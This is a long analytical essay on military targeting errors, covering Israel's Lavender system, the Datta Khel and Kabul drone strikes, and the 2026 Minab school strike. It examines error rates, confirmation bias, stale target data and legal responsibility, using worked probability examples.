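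The officers said the army preferred to attack junior militants at home because they were easier to find there. A man with a continuous combat function is a lawful target even when he is asleep at home, but proportionality limits the harm an attack may do to his family. If he is somewhere else during the strike, the bomb misses him and hits only a civilian home.

Three sources told Abraham that they had witnessed a strike on a private house when the target was not there. Another source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

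Small errors accumulate along such a chain. Suppose the army is right about a man's status 90% of the time, he is carrying his own phone 90% of the time, and he is still in the house when the bomb lands 80% of the time. If errors at each step are independent, only about 65% of strikes will hit the intended fighter.

The army also estimated how many people were in the house instead of counting them. According to Abraham, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as holding five people. But families tend to flee together, so such a house is more likely to hold ten people or none, and it may hold more than ten if relatives have taken shelter there. B. said that the army permitted 15 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first week, lowered the limit to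 five and later raised it again. Under a limit of five, an officer could have approved a strike on that house with all ten residents inside.

The IDF denies that it assessed civilian harm by category, and says it judged each strike using several methods and the information available at the time. It also says Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The officers agreed that Hamas does this, but said many of the homes they bombed were not places of military activity.

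### What 90% accuracy meant

Before the army approved automatic use of the lists, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly included.

This figure is a precision, because the staff sampled people the system had flagged. It is far higher than the 1% that the NSA's best courier model would have achieved if Pakistan had 100 couriers. Much of the difference could come from the base rate. An intelligence database described in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* lists 47,653 active members of the two military wings, about 2% of Gaza's population. If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of the other 2.25 million residents, its false alarm rate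 would be about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of the NSA's first random forest.

Sampling error is a minor problem. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the list's accuracy would run from about 86% to 93%, which means between 2,600 and 5,100 errors in a list of 37,000.

The definition of a correct answer matters more, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers as well as fighters. Abraham describes the check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, while B. described the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. If the staff counted any affiliation as a success, fewer than 90% of the people on the list were fighters. If one in five of the affiliated people had only a civilian role, for example, 72% of the list would be fighters, and more than 10,000 of the 37,000 people would not be.

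It is also unclear what evidence the staff used. If they used the same phone records that produced the scores, their check was no more independent than the travel reviews in the SKYNET programme.

The result also applied only to the threshold in use when staff took their sample. "In a day without targets," B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Superiors shouted for more targets, and the definition of an operative sometimes widened until the system began flagging civil defence staff and police officers. B. also said the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its size changed with the threshold.

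The people added by lowering the threshold are, on average, less likely to be correct targets, so the 90% accuracy rate may not hold for the longest list. Suppose the staff took their sample when the list held 20,000 people, and only 60% of the next 17,000 were correct. The full list would then contain 8,800 errors instead of 3,700. Both figures are estimates of people wrongly listed, not people killed, since the army did not attack everyone it had marked.

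### Twenty seconds of review

A careful reviewer could have caught some of these mistakes. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, often by listening to the person's voice. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably an error.

This check catches only women marked by mistake. If half of the 3,700 errors were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to about 95%. But a militant's brother, a policeman and a man with a second-hand phone would all pass. One source said the system even marked some minors. The final human check used a version of the "military-age male" signature, with less attention to age.

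The IDF says that analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful. Elliott noted that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Even if a directive requires an examination, officers may not carry it out.

One officer defended the practice by saying that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. This defence is only partly convincing. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts. That amount of skilled labour is not impossible for an army planning to kill the people concerned, though it is a lot in an emergency, and half an hour may not be enough to settle a doubtful case.

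B.'s better argument for the machine was that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgment, and Lavender's errors should be compared with those of officers working without it. The army said in a Washington Post story carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. Testing that claim would require an error rate for targets that officers had found by themselves. People also still chose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths, and by B.'s account they did so under pressure and in a vindictive mood.

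The army largely stopped collecting the evidence that could have corrected the system. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers told Abraham that the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. Without this check, nobody could learn from a strike that the target's phone had changed hands or that three families had been in the house.

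### What the later casualty figures can show

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from the intelligence database of 47,653 names. By May 2025, it listed 7,330 members of the two groups as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count included all 8,900 fighters, about 83% of the dead were civilians.

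The database probably undercounts fighters. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that it leaves out members whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's count is probably too low as well, which could raise the civilian share. Israel's former chief of staff said in January 2025 that the army had killed 20,000 militants. Even by that figure, 62% of the 53,000 would be civilians.

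The army first told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting dead militants was a complex intelligence process, and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect its systems. It did not explain what was wrong with them or immediately say why its answer had changed.

These figures are strong evidence that a large majority of the dead were civilians, but very weak evidence about Lavender's accuracy. One officer gave Abraham the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 such houses and kills everyone inside. If the model is right every time, 10,000 of the 11,000 dead are civilians, or 90.9%. If it is wrong about one man in ten, 10,100 are civilians, or 91.8%. A model with 3,700 errors would produce almost the same civilian death toll as a model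 with none, because nearly all of those deaths result from the decision to bomb families.

The overall toll also includes people killed by artillery, ground troops and strikes on buildings that Lavender had no part in choosing. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported an even higher civilian share for the months after March 2025, using data from the conflict monitor Acled. The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. Unless the army later resumed the practice, something else explains the higher share.

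*NAZA*, a later documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It includes interviews with 24 intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA*, up from the original six, though Abraham gathered both sets of testimony. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. If they are right, the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept explains more of the toll than misidentification by software does.

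Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. He cites a report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. The exchange is good evidence of pressure from the top for more targets, but weaker evidence that AI was indispensable, because an army willing to follow Netanyahu's order would not have needed a model.

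In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths, but that total does not show who the dead were or why the army attacked them. A direct test of Lavender would compare its 37,000 names with the 47,653 in the later database, which intelligence sources say comes from documents captured from the armed groups. The army could make that comparison, but it has published neither list.

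## Behaviour misread by human observers: Datta Khel and Kabul

Nothing public suggests that a learned model like SKYNET or Lavender chose the targets at Datta Khel, Pakistan, in 2011 or in Kabul in 2021. In both cases people watched video from American drones, decided that the behaviour they saw was typical of militants, and attacked. If they made the same mistakes as the software, relying on a signature is at least partly to blame.

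### The council at Datta Khel

On the morning of 17 March 2011, missiles from a CIA drone hit two circles of men sitting on open ground in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. Survivors said the men were holding a jirga, a formal council, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction based on witness statements and satellite images, found that the council was in its second day and that the Pakistani military had authorised it ten days earlier. Government-armed tribal police were also there.

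American officials insisted that everyone they had killed was a militant. "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale," one said. Airwars has collected the competing accounts.

| Source | People killed | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | about half the number villagers reported | all militants |
| Taliban sources | 26 | 12 Taliban members |
| Local authority's internal record | 41 | all feared to be local tribesmen |
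| Pakistan's military commander in Waziristan | 42 | mostly innocent, perhaps one or two Taliban |
| Associated Press investigation | 42 caskets, according to a villager | four apparent Taliban |
| Forensic Architecture | at least 43 | civilians |

A US official later told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some of the men had clear connections to al-Qaeda and that all of them had "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants." For most of the dead, the official offered only a behavioural signature. Armed men sitting in a circle could be at a militant meeting or a jirga, and seeing them does little to show which. Another day of video would not have helped much, because observers needed to find out what the meeting was for, which the Pakistani military already knew.

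The CIA may have had intelligence that it has not released. Another possible explanation is retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two people in Lahore. Pakistan had freed him the day before the strike, and a US official reportedly described the attack as retaliation. The American ambassador had reportedly tried to stop the strike, but the CIA's director overruled him. If retaliation was the motive, better analysis of the video might not have saved anyone. Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief all condemned the attack, while the CIA continued to maintain that the strike had killed no civilians.

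### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Much more is known about the Kabul strike, because the US military investigated it twice and The New York Times reconstructed the driver's day. On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan affiliate of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. Over the 36 hours before the drone strike, American commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, some contradictory. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, said at a press briefing that the reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021). They also pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to be using, and the US military watched it with as many as six Reaper drones on the morning of 29 August.

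At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that controlled the drones, did not know who he was and followed his car for eight hours. McKenzie called the attack a self-defence strike, but it was also a signature strike, because the team attacked an unidentified man based on his movements and behaviour.

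*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Azmat Khan, 2023) uses 66 pages of Central Command's investigation to show how analysts interpreted those movements. The table combines Khan's account with McKenzie's timeline and an earlier New York Times reconstruction in the NZ Herald.

| What the drones recorded | How analysts read it | What was probably happening |
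|---|---|---|
| A stop at the watched compound, where a man handed over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| Men unloading bags and jugs at a second compound | A possible match with a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | They were at the aid group's office |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid security cameras | Ahmadi was running errands and driving colleagues |
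| Men carefully loading the boot in the afternoon | Explosives | They were loading containers of water for Ahmadi's family |
| A man approaching the car in a walled courtyard | A co-conspirator | A relative was meeting Ahmadi at home |

The car reached the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51 p.m. According to one person investigators interviewed, new intelligence by then indicated that the airport attack would not happen until the next day. But the team was afraid of losing the car, and it thought the courtyard walls would protect people in the street. The team fired a Hellfire missile at 4:53 p.m.

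The missile killed Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son Zamir, his cousin Naser and seven children. Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) named the children as Faisal, Farzad, Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya. Faisal and Farzad were Ahmadi's sons. Hayat was two years old.

The strike cell had reported only two adult men in the courtyard. Investigators who later reviewed the video could see a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch. The CIA was following the car with its own drone, and its analysts saw children before the missile hit. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former White House counterterrorism official, cites reporting that a breakdown in communication kept this information from reaching the operators in time.

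### How the observations added up

"To the strike cell, this all added up," McKenzie said. But analysts interpreted each new observation in light of the first. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief.

An example with invented numbers shows how much suspicion can distort a team's judgement. Suppose that after the first stop the team thought there was a 20% chance that this was the attackers' car, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then made five more observations, such as the jugs and the winding route. Aid workers also carry jugs and make many stops, so suppose each observation was only 1.2 times as likely if the driver was an attacker as if he was not. If the five observations were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 2.5 and raise the chance to 38%. But people who already suspect a bomb are likely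 to see explosives instead of jugs. If they treat each observation as three times as likely from an attacker, they multiply the odds by 243 and become 98% sure.

The additional confidence comes from counting the first suspicion repeatedly. The jugs looked like explosives largely because the car had stopped at the compound, so they weren't further evidence that the stop was sinister.

Now suppose the first stop meant nothing, and the attackers' car was one of 10,000 white Corollas in Kabul. Even if each of the five observations tripled the odds, the chance that Ahmadi's car was the attackers' would be only about 2.4%. In this example, nearly all of the team's confidence depends on the first stop.

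That stop was poor evidence. The Times found that the building was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, who denied any connection with Islamic State, and a senior US military official said analysts were considering whether the real safe house was next door. McKenzie maintained that ISIS-K had used the compound, saying rockets were launched from it the next day, but Central Command's investigators put the launch site about 200 metres away. Toyota Corollas are also the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, according to Just Security, so one could easily have stopped at the compound by chance.

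The original warning may well have been right, since Times journalists identified the vehicle that launched the rockets as a white Toyota. The strike cell had good reason to look for a white Toyota but followed the wrong one.

The report about the cell leader delivering supplies deserves more weight than the other observations because it did not come from the drone video. It was evidence that ISIS-K was moving supplies somewhere in Kabul. But nothing published indicates that the report identified Ahmadi's car or the aid office, and people unload bags all over a large city at any hour. The military says classified intelligence contained other links between his car and the plot, but outsiders cannot assess them.

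Some of what the drones recorded could have counted in Ahmadi's favour. He stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, which a driver carrying a bomb for ISIS-K, the Taliban's enemy, would have had reason to avoid. He dropped his passengers off one by one in the late afternoon, as someone giving colleagues a lift home would. But once analysts were prepared to read an indirect route as evasion, his driving could hardly clear him. The NSA's analysts had a similar problem when they treated phones already under surveillance as confirmation of their model and all others as discoveries.

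A check that did not depend on the video would therefore have been more useful than further watching. The second compound was the office of an American aid organisation, in a city where US forces had operated for almost 20 years. Just Security criticised the military for either not having a full list of such places or not giving it to the team. Knowing whose office it was would have suggested an ordinary reason for the bags and jugs, though it would not have proved Ahmadi innocent.

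The misreading continued after the missile hit. Witnesses took a fireball as evidence of explosives in the car. Central Command said publicly that powerful secondary explosions indicated "a large amount of explosive material inside," as Good Morning America reported. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". Military analysts later concluded that the fireball probably came from a propane tank behind the car.

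Khan found that members of the strike team learned of possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes of the strike. Within three hours, she found, analysts had reviewed the video frame by frame and assessed that three children were dead. An officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan of this assessment. Central Command nonetheless said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. It acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water.

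### The inspector general's findings

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who was outside the chain of command for the strike. Said's team interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had been directly involved. His report is classified, but a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns." Said found no violation of law, including the law of war.

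He told reporters that the intelligence could support the view that this was the car they wanted, "but you can also interpret it as benign," according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He still thought the team's conclusion was "not unreasonable" given what it had. Both statements can be true, since the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, but they don't settle whether it was reasonable to fire without testing the benign interpretation, particularly if the attack on the airport was a day away. McKenzie said that it was "not a rushed strike", but also that the team lacked the time to study the target's normal pattern of life.

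Said described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He found no criminal negligence by any individual and left discipline to commanders. Austin then asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, who led Special Operations Command, for recommendations. McKenzie had already called himself "fully responsible" for the strike. Both generals proposed changes to procedure but recommended no punishment. Austin accepted their advice in December 2021. His spokesman attributed the strike to a breakdown in process rather than negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*.

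Said had recommended better information sharing, a review of how strike teams check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias. In August 2022, the Pentagon included training on cognitive bias in a wider plan to prevent civilian deaths. As of January 2023, Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received no money from the US government, although McKenzie had said in his first briefing that the military was exploring payments.

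### How often observers make this mistake

Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against generalising from it. The best evidence against that warning comes from confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The New York Times sued for these files and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. In 216 of the files it obtained, military reviewers concluded that an airstrike had probably harmed civilians. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces the newspaper's analysis, for which Khan and her colleagues also visited almost 100 strike sites in the two countries.

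Pentagon records list misidentification, in which forces mistake civilians for fighters, in 4% of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured.

The 17% figure is rough. Reporters could locate the impact site and find witnesses in 35 of the cases the Pentagon had accepted. If the percentage refers to those 35, it represents six incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 34%. The sites were also not a random sample, since many were in Mosul.

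Even so, the Pentagon's 4% figure is probably too low. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a strike site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. They relied mostly on video, often the same kind that had misled the people who ordered the strike. Larry Lewis, the casualty researcher who had compared drones with other aircraft in Afghanistan, and a colleague argued in 2018 that a military with few troops on the ground should expect to undercount misidentification.

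The files cover only strikes that someone had already suspected of harming civilians, so neither figure is an error rate for airstrikes in general. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal came closer to such a rate by surveying 103 strike sites in three areas of northern Iraq. One strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the US-led coalition was reporting. In about half of those cases, or roughly one strike in ten, they found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. Some of these strikes may have resulted from old intelligence rather than misread behaviour, and the two journalists had limited access to the intelligence behind them.

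The files are more useful for showing how the mistakes happened. Observers watched men on five motorcycles riding "in formation" and wrongly took this as the signature of an imminent attack. In November 2016 a special operations team looking for an explosives factory in Syria saw white bags in a compound and judged that they contained ammonium nitrate, though they most likely held cotton. The team hit a truck that had left the compound, took the secondary explosions as further proof and got approval to bomb three buildings.

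In 2015, a strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Analysts had identified the house as a car-bomb factory. They saw someone open the gate for a guest and considered this typical of an Islamic State headquarters. They also treated the apparent absence of women as confirmation, although women in the household rarely went out because Islamic State controlled the city. The military's reviewers noted that the video showed no "overtly nefarious activity".

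Analysts planned the Razzo strike over several weeks, so it is hard to blame on the pressure of an imminent attack. They watched the house for only 95 minutes in total. In the Times's sample, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance as in others. A Central Command spokesman agreed that confirmation bias was "a real concern", but said that Islamic State hid among civilians and that crews often had to act quickly.

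Human observers, unlike a fixed score, can think of another explanation for what they see. Before a strike on a suspected chemical weapons plant in Mosul in March 2016, officials noticed ten children playing nearby and decided that they were only passing through. A representative of the US Agency for International Development argued that the children probably lived there. Military officials dismissed her concerns, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner.

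People can also explain their reasoning afterwards. One official in the Kabul case told investigators he had believed the people in the courtyard were part of the plot largely because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone ran. The NSA slides contain no comparable explanation of why the model gave an Al Jazeera reporter such a high score. Said's team could see the innocent interpretation of Ahmadi's day after studying the evidence for weeks, but the strike cell had the same evidence for eight hours and was still treating him as a bomber when it fired.

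## A database entry that stood for a building: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officers had relied on a database entry that classified the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. In the Kabul strike, by contrast, the strike cell misread a man it had followed for eight hours.

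The database entry was a proxy in the same way as a rifle or a phone. The strike was not a signature strike, though, because nobody chose the target based on how people there behaved. The legal test is what purpose a building serves at the time of the attack, but the entry reflected what analysts had believed years earlier. The missiles hit the place the entry described, so a more accurate weapon would not have saved anyone.

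### The strike and the dead

When the missiles struck, staff were sending pupils home because the war had begun. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less, according to testimony collected in Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026). Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers, said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 a.m. and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that after the first explosion the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room and called their parents. The second missile hit that area too. Iran's education ministry reported three strikes.

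Early reports gave higher death tolls than later ones. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the number killed at 175 or more, and the UN human rights chief referred to "a reported 168" in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. At first, Iranian officials could not identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain why the early totals were too high.

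Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also investigated the strike. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported the mission's count as 157, while *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gave at least 156. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above, though many news reports described it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

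The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. That pattern suggests that the school was one of a planned set of targets and was not hit by a stray missile.

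### From naval base to school

The New York Times (2026) reported that the school shares a block with buildings of the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and that its site was once part of the navy's base. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis by a retired US Army lawyer, describes how the site changed between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence between the building and the base, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

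An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them, but the people preparing the attack missed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and unconnected computer systems as the two central failures that investigators found. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the targeting data, still labelled the building as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly turned that data into coordinates without checking it against recent images.

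Later approvals could do little to correct the mistake if they relied on the same entry, since several people can approve a target without any of them checking what the building is. As Orenstein points out, a military lawyer who accepted the DIA's label would have had no reason to object to the target. The label would also have distorted any estimate of civilian deaths.

Commentators disagree about how easy the change was to see. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the differences in the satellite images subtle, while Orenstein calls the school's decoration a strong visual marker. Albergotti has a point, because a fence and a sports field seen from above may also belong to a barracks, and the colour of a wall is hard to make out. But the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, so an internet search would have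 been a better check than another look at the images, as a list of aid offices would have been in Kabul.

The United States had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

### Old records and a thousand targets

A target list can become dangerous even if every entry was correct when analysts wrote it. Suppose that 1% of the buildings on it are converted to civilian use each year and nobody updates the list. After ten years, about 9.6% of the entries are wrong, and an attack on 1,000 of the buildings would hit about 96 civilian ones.

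The age of a record is easy to measure. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 entries are ten years old and the other 800 are one year old. At the same rate of change, the old entries contain about 19 errors and the newer ones about eight. If checking a building takes half an hour, 50 analysts could check all the old entries in two hours and find most of the errors. A drone crew in Yemen had no comparable shortcut, because it could not sort armed men by how likely they were to be guards.

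The Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts of this kind. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said this directly contributed to the strike. If the sources are right, the missed note matters less than it first appears, because officers could tell from the warnings that their information was old, even without knowing that an analyst had seen changes at the site.

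They were working with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The software can also suggest targets, help to rank them, and recommend munitions. Within Maven, the military uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder.

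Software like this speeds up planning much more than it speeds up checking. Spending half an hour confirming what a building is would add little to a day of planning, but it would take three times as long as a plan made in ten minutes, so an officer with hundreds of targets has a reason to skip it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this happened at Minab. On its account, even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it helped turn that intelligence into decisions at great speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

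The argument is convincing for targets that appear during a battle, but weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years, in a war whose opening day the attackers chose. At half an hour per target, 50 analysts could have checked all 1,000 in ten hours. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The software made it possible to attack 1,000 targets in a day, but commanders decided how much checking to require first.

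### People, data or software

Albergotti argued in the news site Semafor on 18 March that people were to blame. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen well in advance from a list the US military had built up over decades. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. On this view, human analysts overlooked the school or failed to record it, and software able to compare thousands of images and web pages might have caught the error.

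Much of this account describes how the US military normally selects targets, so it is weaker evidence about this strike. Albergotti writes that the compound was "likely" on the list, and that his sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

An internal American inquiry reached a similar conclusion early on, attributing the strike to human error and denying that the technology had caused the misidentification, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The article objects to separating human error from the technology, because targeting software affects which information people see and the decisions they make.

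The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner illustrates the objection. The combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the symbol, including the aircraft's size, but shot it down and killed 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions. The crew chose to fire, but might have chosen differently without the wrong symbol on the screen.

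In September, Bloomberg published an account that put more of the blame on software, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, the officials described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's AI. Bloomberg also reported that stale data and staff cuts contributed, and that Maven had recommended the site.

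Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Semafor's and spoke six months later, so their account deserves more weight. It doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. Maven could have recommended the site because it was already on the old list, in which case human analysts introduced the error and the software passed it on. "Overreliance" also describes a failing of the people who used the software, even if the design encouraged it.

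Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and the officials who weakened it. After publishing its 2022 plan to prevent civilian deaths, the Defense Department hired about 166 people to carry it out. She writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the offices. Crootof also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The cuts therefore removed people who worked on a common and well-documented problem. She also suggests that the children died because of the cuts, but this is harder to establish because it would require evidence that one of those employees would have reviewed this target and had the authority to stop the strike.

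On the public evidence, the error began in the data and went uncorrected before the strike because of a decision not to re-check old records. The software's role is less certain. It may have brought the site to officers' attention, made the old label look more reliable than it was, or simply helped them attack so many places that they stopped checking.

### Whether the strike was a war crime

Orenstein concluded in March that the strike was probably unlawful but probably not a war crime. The school was a civilian building, so attacking it violated the rule of distinction on its face. The United States reads that rule as allowing for reasonable, good-faith mistakes. But Orenstein found a separate breach of the duty to take feasible precautions, because the building was a fixed target, its new use was visible in unclassified images, and the officers relied on data that was years out of date.

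A war crime requires more. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court and that the United States has not joined, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Orenstein argued that negligence, even gross negligence, would not meet the treaty's requirement of intent and knowledge, and that nobody involved in the targeting appeared to have known the building was a school. He thought a court-martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty to update or check the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that the service member intended to hit a school.

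In September, the UN mission went further and rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during the attack on the base. It found no evidence of military activity at the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026), and said that American forces had attacked the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

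The mission and Orenstein disagree partly about the law. If a war crime requires intent and knowledge, an officer who honestly believed the building was a barracks did not commit one. If recklessness is enough, an officer who knew that belief might well be wrong and attacked anyway may have committed one.

They also differ about what the officers knew. Orenstein wrote more than three months before CNN reported the ignored warnings. An alert that a record is old would not prove that an officer knew the building was a school. It is much better evidence of recklessness, but how strong depends on how often old records are wrong. In the invented example, a ten-year-old entry has roughly a 10% chance of describing a civilian building. Many people would consider that a substantial risk when the attack could kill everyone inside and the check would take half an hour.

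The mission's finding has limits. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the UN Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and had documented only some of the violations there, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). They also had to infer what American officers were thinking without help from Washington, which did not reply to three letters, according to Shalev. Ynet reports that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it well enough. If so, the old database entry was not their only reason for the attack.

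President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, without evidence. According to Lawfare, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not deliberately target a school. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the explosion at the school with an American missile. Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school intentionally. That may well be true, but it does not rebut the mission's finding of recklessness.

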